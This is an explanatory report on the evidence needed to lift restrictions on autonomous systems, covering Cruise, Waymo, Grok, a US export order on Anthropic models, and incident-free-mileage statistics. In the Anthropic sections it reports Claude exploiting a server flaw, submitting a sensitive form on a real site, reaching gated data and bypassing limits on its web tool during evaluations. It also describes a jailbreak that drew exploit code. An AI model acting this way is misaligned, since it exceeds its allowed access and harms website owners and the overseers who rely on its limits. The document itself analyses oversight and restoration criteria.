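The weak point was the human reviewers who wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and automated monitors flag 90 of these along with 90 sound ones. Reviewers see that half the warnings are false, become skeptical, and wrongly dismiss 30 of the correct ones. That leaves 40 faulty environments in use, including the 10 the monitors missed. Perfect monitors would still leave about 33 if reviewers dismissed a third of the correct warnings, while perfect reviewers would leave only 10. Anthropic said in August that it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

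The company applied a similar idea to its staff. In a security effort that began in early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Without such criteria, people tend to return to their old work as soon as another deadline seems more urgent.

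But exit criteria cover only the risks people thought of when writing them. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments, so most teams had met their criteria before the company discovered in July that its models had been attacking real systems.

### The suspension of live internet access in October

On October 9, Anthropic reported a different set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved the websites of U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and considered the behavior much less severe than the earlier incidents.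 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Whether this shows that the August fixes failed depends on when each action happened. A case is a recurrence only if the fix was already in place and covered the system involved. For example, if Claude submitted the sensitive form in July, before the August 31 report, the case doesn't count against the measures announced there. If Claude submitted it in late September, while running under the new monitors, the case does count against them. The September search ruled out only other cases as severe as the first four, so it doesn't settle whether the fixes failed.

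The broad suspension makes sense while the company works out what these cases have in common, because it keeps a model under evaluation away from real websites whatever the cause of its behavior. However, some of the actions happened during ordinary internal use, which a limit on evaluations doesn't cover.

The restriction may also make one problem worse. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If every internal evaluation now uses imitation websites, the company will learn less about how a model behaves on real ones. As of early December, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has restored live access, or what conditions would have to be met first.

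## What authorities require before they lift a restriction

Anthropic could set its own conditions for restarting its evaluations, because it had stopped them itself. When an authority imposes a restriction, the authority decides when it ends, and the company has to work out what would persuade it. The restoration criteria, meaning the conditions that a company must meet before its scope can widen again, can call for very different kinds of evidence. If a robotaxi company's cars have been driving into floods, an authority could ask for:

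- a described fix, where the company explains what it changed, for example that new software stops the car at deep water
- a demonstrated fix, where the company shows that the change works, perhaps by sending cars towards a flooded test road 200 times while officials watch
- a measured result, where the company reaches a set number in real operation, such as fewer than one flood entry per 1,000 flooded roads met

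A description is the quickest evidence to produce, but also the weakest. The strongest is a measured result, which the company can only get by operating, and the restriction may prevent that. In the cases below, authorities mostly accepted descriptions and promises, sometimes backed by tests whose pass mark they didn't publish.

### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had its deployment scope cut twice in California in 2023. In August, after several incidents in San Francisco, including a collision with a fire truck, the California DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The limit was to last until the department finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action, with no numerical threshold for either condition.

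On the night of October 2, a driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Halving the fleet had reduced the chance that a Cruise car would be there, but it hadn't changed how the car would respond after a collision.

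Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't tell them that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's commercial permit with immediate effect, on two grounds. The first was that the car's attempt to pull over suggested Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

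The California DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. The car in the crash was operating under the commercial permit, but the department reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way (California DMV, 2023). Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could still collect evidence. The suspension had no set length (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

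To get its permits back, Cruise had to demonstrate that it had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". This requires more than a description of the action, but a company could meet it by proving that it had acted, without proving that the action worked. The reinstatement form attached to the order has space for a name, a signature and a date, but not for evidence. The department said it had told Cruise how to apply and would not approve anything until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

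Cruise dealt with the driving fault fairly quickly. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a crash like this one. It took longer to address the misrepresentation. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives. In January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

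In spring 2024 Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix, first with people driving the cars and then with the software driving and a safety driver at the wheel. It later did the same in Dallas and Houston. That autumn it brought a few supervised cars back to the Bay Area, as its remaining California permit allowed. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market. California had not reinstated the driverless permits, so nobody outside the department knows what it would have required to reinstate them.

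### Why lost candor needs different evidence

For a driving fault, the natural evidence is test results and driving data. The company supplies nearly all of this evidence, so its value depends on whether the company would report a bad result.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a fix works. If it does, the company will report a successful test 95% of the time. If it doesn't, an honest company will report success only 5% of the time, through bad luck in testing, but a company that tends to leave out bad news will do so 50% of the time. After a report of success, the chance that the fix works is

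honest company: (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 98%

less candid company: (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

In this invented example, the same test report leaves the regulator with about eight times as much doubt. More reports of the same kind won't reduce that doubt much if the company is filtering all of them. A million trouble-free miles wouldn't show whether the company is candid, because they give it nothing awkward to disclose.

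The regulator therefore needs evidence that the company can't filter, such as direct access to complete sensor logs, or an outside auditor who picks crashes at random and compares the logs with what the company reported. It can also ask for a written account of every serious crash, signed by a named executive, which makes an omission easier to prove and punish. NHTSA took a similar approach in September 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and to report more about its operations for at least two years. Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the October 2023 crash.

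An investigation that the company commissions falls somewhere in between. Quinn Emanuel's report was harsh about Cruise's leaders, which makes it more believable, but Cruise chose and paid the firm. The report could explain how the omission happened, but only time and independent checks could show whether Cruise would disclose the next bad crash.

Settling whether the company was candid makes sense as a first step, because the regulator has to rely on the company's data to judge the driving. California's order called both grounds, candor and driving, "deficiencies" and applied the same wording to each.

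### California's lifting clauses

California's 2026 rules changed the wording of what the California DMV must verify. Under the older rule for testing permits, *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, the department had to verify that the company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". Under section 228.24(c) of the new deployment rules, which covers suspensions, revocations and restrictions, it must verify that the company "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed. For an operational restriction, the company can apply under section 228.22(d) by submitting data "describing how the deficiencies" have been addressed.

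Read literally, both clauses require the company to describe a fix. But both also make lifting the restriction depend on the department's "satisfaction" that the company has addressed the deficiencies, so officials can require a demonstration or a measured result. Once they are satisfied, they must lift the restriction and can't keep it as a punishment.

The rules are much more specific when a company wants to expand. Under section 228.12(b), a company must file an amended application before it adds a road type or a new area, raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, or changes its hours. Section 228.08(a)(2) sets out what the application must contain. For an ordinary robotaxi company, the two routes compare like this:

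| | Lifting an operational restriction | Adding a road type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Data describing how the company addressed the deficiencies | An updated safety case, supported by road tests or simulation |
| Minimum driving | None | 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads, throughout the intended operational design domain |
| Outside experts | No provision | The department may consult them on the safety case |
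| Standard | The department is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies | The department is satisfied that there is no unreasonable risk |
| Deadline for the department | None | 30 business days to check that the application is complete, then 30 more to ask for corrections |

So the department sets a lower minimum for a company it has barred from freeways after dangerous incidents than for one that has never driven on them. The barred company can apply with data describing its fix, while the new one must test on freeways and make a full safety argument. This assumes that a restriction leaves the original permit intact, so that lifting it doesn't count as adding a road type. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo from freeways after such incidents, as Paoletto reported.

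This is defensible because the restricted company has already passed the application process once and may have driven millions of miles on the road type in question. Another 25,000 miles wouldn't add much, and 50 test cars driving 100 miles a day would finish them in five days. The mileage rule also sets no maximum number of incidents, so the department has to judge the results. The updated safety case is more useful because the company has to argue in writing why the changed system is safe.

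The clauses also have to cover very different problems. The department can restrict a permit over a lapse in insurance, which more driving would not fix. A fixed mileage could also mislead, since a company could drive 25,000 miles on dry roads to support a fix for floods. With flexible wording, officials can ask for flood tests in one case and complete crash logs in another, and they can ask for more evidence as they learn about the cause.

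The drawback is that nobody knows the standard in advance, so a company can't plan its tests around it. The company also can't easily challenge a refusal to lift the restriction, because hearings on these orders deal only with the grounds for imposing them. Political pressure can lead officials to lift a restriction early or never lift it. Outsiders can't tell whether two companies with similar faults got similar treatment.

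It seems better to keep the regulation's wording flexible but make each individual order specific. When the department restricts a company, it knows what went wrong, or soon will, and nothing in the rules prevents it from writing down what evidence it expects for that fault.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's first order against a released AI model included even less detail about how it would end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs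 on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

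The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone.

The legal basis for the order was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Export law therefore had no established test for when a chatbot is safe to switch back on. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what criteria he would use to rescind the order or restore public access, and who would decide. He doesn't appear to have published any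 criteria before lifting the order.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, but Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

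Anthropic's main technical evidence was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

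This is a demonstrated fix for one technique, with a measured result, but it's hard to know how much protection that result implies. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But an attacker could also switch to a different technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

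The fix may also have removed little danger. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak had added little danger. If the government was worried about something broader, such as foreign spies finding other ways around the safeguards, blocking one technique didn't address that concern. CAISI's tests may have covered it, but outsiders can't check without published results.

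The return of Mythos 5 fits the stated reason for the restriction better than the return of Fable 5 does. If the danger is that a hostile government could get the model, limiting access to a list of approved organizations addresses it directly. Fable 5 went back to users around the world, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Anthropic did accept a narrower range of tasks for Fable 5, because the new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the older model Opus 4.8.

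The rest of what Anthropic gave was promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Reuters reported that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). These commitments could make the next incident easier to handle, but they aren't evidence that Fable 5 had become safer since June 12.

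They also make it hard to separate the safety decision from the bargaining. The administration and Anthropic had been in open conflict since Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle the dispute because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), could not determine which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

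Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one. The need for speed is a good reason to skip that review when imposing an emergency order, but a weaker one two weeks later, when the department is deciding whether to lift it.

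Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard, a scale for rating jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could suspend a model when a jailbreak scores above one cutoff and restore the model once the developer has brought the score below another. The companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, so somebody else should probably choose the cutoffs.

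### The national blocks on Grok

In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images of real people. Indonesia acted first, on January 10, to protect "women, children and the larger community", as Fortune (2026) reported. All three lifted their blocks within about three weeks:

| Country | Blocked | Lifted | Assurance | How the authority checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
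| Philippines | January 16 | January 21 | Grok would stop offering image manipulation | A technical assessment by several agencies |
| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place | A meeting with X's representatives |
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 | A letter setting out planned safeguards | Testing to follow after the return |

The Philippine commitment was the easiest to verify. According to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the country's cybercrime center said the developer had promised to remove the image-manipulation tools altogether. An official can check that a tool is gone by looking for it, but checking a filter requires trying many prompts. *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (Darang, 2026) reports that the government had also carried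 out a technical assessment of Grok's image features.

Malaysia's regulator relied on the company's word. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that X "has confirmed" the measures, and The Sun Malaysia notes that the regulator didn't specify what they were. Because nobody outside the meeting was told, this barely counts as a described fix, at least in public.

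Indonesia was more open about the weakness of its evidence. Alexander Sabar, the official responsible, said that X's written commitment was "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervisory process", according to BABL AI's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*. The Florida broadcaster WFTV reported that Indonesian authorities would verify and test X's measures themselves. It was odd to restore access before doing this, because a block on a country's users doesn't have to stop officials from testing a chatbot. They could have run the tests first and restored access if Grok passed.

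Such a test would have taken little effort. After X announced its new curbs, nine Reuters reporters tried a series of prompts on Grok. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026), published two days after Indonesia lifted its block, reports that Grok still produced sexualized images of people at times, even when the reporters warned it that the subjects did not consent. The results show that X's announcement of new safeguards was poor evidence that they worked, though they don't prove that X broke its promises to the three governments, because its limits differed by country.

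The governments may have had less leverage than it seems, because people can get around a national block with a VPN, and a long block also takes away Grok's harmless uses. A quick written promise, backed by the threat of another block, may have been the best they could get, though the threat only works if someone keeps testing Grok.

### Setting criteria in advance

NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, advises organizations that withdraw an AI system to preserve records, look for the root cause, and set criteria for redeploying updated components. It recommends retiring any component that can't be updated to meet those criteria. NIST doesn't suggest specific criteria or numbers. The guidance is voluntary and written for organizations that run AI systems, but a regulator could follow it too.

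To check that the driving fault was fixed, criteria of this kind might have required Cruise to replay the October 2 crash in simulation with 500 variations in speed, position and type of impact. The car would have had to stay put in every case where a person could be underneath. Cruise would then have repeated 20 of the variations, chosen by department staff, on a test track with a dummy. To check its candor, the company would have had to hand over complete sensor logs within 24 hours of any crash with an injury, and for six months an outside auditor would have compared a random sample of logs with the company's reports. The logs would have come from supervised testing, which Cruise was still allowed to do.

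The exact numbers are debatable, but Cruise would have known what to work on, and the public could have seen whether it succeeded. The department could still have changed the criteria if new facts came out, as long as it gave its reasons.

Such criteria are best written early, before the company has worked on a fix for months and both sides want the matter closed. But the authority may not know the cause that early. Lutnick issued his order three days after the models were released, when a detailed standard would have been guesswork. He could still have named the office that would decide, the kind of test it would run, and a date by which it would publish the pass mark.

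## How much incident-free operation counts as evidence

An authority that wants a measured result before it lifts a restriction will often ask for a certain amount of operation without an incident. But incidents can be rare even when a system has a serious fault, so a clean stretch may only be luck. Suppose incidents happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then

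P(no incidents) = e^(−rn).

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of going n miles without one is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n clean miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean stretch this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

Take a robotaxi fleet that had one incident per 100,000 miles before a fix (an invented rate):

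| Clean miles since the fix | Chance if the fix did nothing | Chance if it cut the rate tenfold | 95% upper bound on the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 3 per 100,000 miles |
| 300,000 | 5% | 74% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 3 million | Practically zero | 5% | 1 per million miles |

A record of 100,000 incident-free miles is weak evidence of improvement. The company needs about 300,000 to reject "no change" in the incident rate at the usual 5% level, and about 3 million to show a tenfold improvement.

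The last row also shows that a test allowing no incidents can reject an effective fix. A fix that cut the rate exactly tenfold would pass the 3-million-mile test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to cut the rate about 285-fold. A regulator can make the test fairer by lengthening it to about 4.7 million miles and allowing one incident, which gives the same upper bound on the incident rate. A fleet with one incident per 10 million miles would pass the longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one.

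The company also has to decide in advance when the count starts. If it restarts the count after every incident and reports its first 300,000 miles without one, it will reach that total after about 1.9 million miles on average, even if the fix does nothing. A stop rule helps prevent this. The old rate may also be an overestimate, because companies tend to measure it after a bad spell (regression to the mean).

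### The 2016 mileage estimates and today's fleets

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, used this kind of calculation to ask how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in their data. These are the miles required:

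| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no incident occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

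A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone.

Waymo's total has since grown about 200-fold. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it would have passed 275 million in July, but those miles support the claim about deaths only if there were no deaths and the same system drove all of them. Driving the 11 billion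 miles would still take more than 50 years.

Fleets can now gather evidence on more common incidents quickly. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter covers about 550,000 a day, so it could finish the 300,000 miles in the worked example in 13 hours and the 3 million in less than a week. Injury rates can now be measured too. By its own count, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

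### Adding what was known before

The zero-incident bound ignores everything except the miles. A company that has found the cause of a fault and tested a repair has some reason to expect success before its cars drive anywhere. Suppose an assessor gives a 70% chance that the fix cut the rate tenfold and a 30% chance that it did nothing. After 100,000 clean miles, Bayes' rule gives

(0.7 × e^(−0.1)) / (0.7 × e^(−0.1) + 0.3 × e^(−1)) ≈ 85%.

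The figure is 97% after 300,000 clean miles. One incident in the first 100,000 miles would reduce the figure from 70% to 36%, and the fleet would need about 256,000 extra clean miles to make up for it.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If it were 30% instead of 70%, the first 100,000 clean miles would raise the probability that the fix worked only to 51%. It is reasonable to base the prior on how often similar fixes have worked. Waymo's cars kept making illegal maneuvers around school buses after a software fix, so 70% could be generous for a first attempt. The company that wants its deployment scope restored shouldn't be the only one to choose the prior.

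The calculation also allows for only two outcomes, a tenfold cut in the rate or no change. If the assessor splits the remaining 30% equally between "no change" and "halved the rate", the probability of a tenfold cut after 300,000 incident-free miles falls from 97% to 93%. Many other outcomes are possible, and nobody can give a well-founded probability for each.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

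Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed a method for this problem called conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that an assessor can often defend a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below some level, but not a complete probability distribution. The assessor therefore states only the partial belief, and the method uses the observed miles to update every distribution that fits it. The result is the lowest confidence that any of the updated distributions gives.

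Say the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some looser limit p. When there have been no incidents, the worst case puts the good outcomes exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p. Any other arrangement makes the clean miles look better. The guaranteed confidence in the claim is then approximately

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

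For the worked example, θ is 70% and ε is one incident per million miles:

| Claim | 100,000 clean miles | 300,000 clean miles | 1 million clean miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fix reduced the rate | 85% | 97% | Over 99% |
| It at least halved the rate | 78% | 89% | 99% |
| It cut the rate at least tenfold | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first row has the same numbers as the simpler calculation, but they now support a weaker claim. The assessor can be at least 85% confident that the fix helped, without assuming anything about how the other 30% is spread. The last row never changes, because the remaining 30% could all lie on rates just over one per million, which are hard to distinguish from one per million using incident-free miles.

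Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. The method keeps the shape of the prior from adding hidden optimism, but it can't correct an initial confidence (θ) that is too high.

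An operator may care less about the accident rate than about getting through the next few months without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much future operation a clean record supports. If an assessor is initially 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, a clean record gives 95% confidence of no accident over a further period of operation five times as long. That initial confidence is more reasonable for a simple vehicle in a mine than for a robotaxi, which almost certainly has some faults.

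### Several failures at one site

All these calculations treat incidents as independent. Suppose the old rate of one per 100,000 miles came from seven incidents in 700,000 miles, and all seven cars failed at one site, as seven Waymo vehicles did in a freeway closure in 2026. The fleet would then have met only one dangerous situation in 700,000 miles. If such situations arise at random, the fleet would have an 87% chance of driving 100,000 clean miles without any improvement, and the company would need about 2.1 million clean miles, rather than 300,000, to reject "no change".

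Incident-free runs cluster too. If 100 cars pass the same well-marked closure in an afternoon, that is closer to one successful test than to 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this kind of correlation by letting a system's chance of failing depend on whether its previous run failed.

Another approach is to count groups of related events. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, contains many test cases derived from 76 source tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in its results, it draws 76 tasks at random, with repeats allowed and all the cases from each task kept together, and measures how much the results vary across 5,000 such samples. A robotaxi company could resample sites or storms in the same way.

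Seven failures at one site are still worse than one, because they endanger more people. They are also less likely to be a fluke, since one car after another made the same mistake. So a regulator has good reason to restrict the fleet quickly after such a cluster, even though it is weak evidence of how often such situations arise.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Incident-free miles are weak evidence that a problem is fixed if the cars rarely met the hazard while driving them. Suppose the incidents in the worked example all happened at construction closures, which the cars met once per 10,000 miles and mishandled one time in ten. The rate is still one incident per 100,000 miles. In 300,000 miles the cars would meet about 30 closures, and unimproved cars would have only a 4% chance of handling all 30 correctly (0.9³⁰). But if the company drove those miles on routes with a tenth as many closures,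 the cars would meet about three, and unimproved cars would have a 73% chance of handling them all correctly.

Counting closures avoids this problem. By the 3/n rule, 30 closures without a failure show a failure rate of at most about one in ten, and 300 show a rate of at most one in 100. A company could stage 300 closures on a test track much sooner than its cars would encounter that many on the road, although staged closures may be more orderly than real ones.

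Waymo's overall record therefore didn't show whether its cars could handle construction on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California intervened after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers uses benchmarks for surface streets and excludes freeways. Similarly, if a chatbot has encouraged users' delusions, a million conversations about recipes are no evidence that its developer has fixed the problem. The evidence has to come from conversations with users who show signs of delusion.

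*CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. An assessor can then calculate the overall failure probability for a new mix of situations, which is useful when an operator is about to restore roads or tasks that the restriction had removed.

These methods need detailed logs. A fleet has to record the closures it handled correctly as well as those it got wrong, but a car that fails to notice a closure may not log it. Logs also need to distinguish between kinds of failure, such as a safety monitor braking when there is no hazard and missing a real one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs recording both simply as "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to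 use them conservatively.

### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, miles driven before a software change are evidence only about the old version. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider the objection that this is too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable and the old evidence is therefore still relevant, though somewhat less so. They also note that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

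In the worked example, the assessor was 97% confident in the fix after 300,000 clean miles. If the next update has a 5% chance of undoing the fix, confidence falls to 92%, and the fleet needs about 118,000 more clean miles to get back to 97%. Waymo's fleet could drive that distance in about five hours. A company with 20 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than a month, by which time there may be another update.

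The loss can be much larger for claims about deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under their favorable prior. If the assessor is 99% sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. This happens because the assessor had strong direct reasons to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison.

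Changes in driving conditions cause a similar loss. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. Although the assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 incident-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

Companies can reduce the loss with regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. Suppose these tests catch 80% of the updates that undo the fix. If an update passes, the chance that it has undone the fix falls from 5% to about 1%, and the fleet needs about 35,000 extra miles instead of 118,000.

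A company can also argue that a change is local. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* makes this argument for conventional software, where replacing one component may affect only some of the paths through the program, so engineers needn't measure the others again. The argument is plausible for a corrected map or a new speed limit, but much weaker for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its behavior in situations unrelated to the fault. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may even make the failure rate rise and fall with no clear improvement.

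*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends assessing the impact of each proposed change, planning what to verify again, and updating the safety case afterwards. It also notes that a phased release can leave several versions running at once. A company then has to count miles separately for each version, or it may credit a new version with an older version's record.

### Near misses and other leading indicators

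A leading indicator is a measure that may predict harm, such as near misses or hard braking, while a lagging indicator counts harm that has happened. Leading indicators are attractive because they occur more often. Suppose the fleet in the worked example had 20 near misses for every incident, or one per 5,000 miles. Without any improvement, it would average 20 near misses in 100,000 miles. If it had only two, luck would be an extremely unlikely explanation, whereas zero incidents over the same distance could easily be luck.

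But this only shows that near misses have become rarer. To conclude that incidents have too, the company has to assume that there are still about 20 near misses per incident, and a fix can change that ratio. For example, if new software brakes less often for objects it is uncertain about, hard braking will fall, but the car may hit more of those objects.

Using crashes as a stand-in for deaths requires the same assumption. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would need only about 1 million miles. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop a crash from becoming fatal.

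Waymo's data allow a rough check on how stable such ratios are. Its percentages imply about 183 injury crashes through June 2026, three of them serious or fatal. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, of which 58, or roughly one in 18, would have been serious or fatal. At that ratio, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes, more than three times the actual number. The comparison isn't exact, because Waymo adjusts the human figures for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones, and some police reports may be missing. Still, the lower number of injury crashes correctly indicated that serious crashes would also be lower, but gave a poor estimate of the size of the reduction. The ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but it could underestimate them for a system that has few minor crashes and an unusually high share of severe ones.

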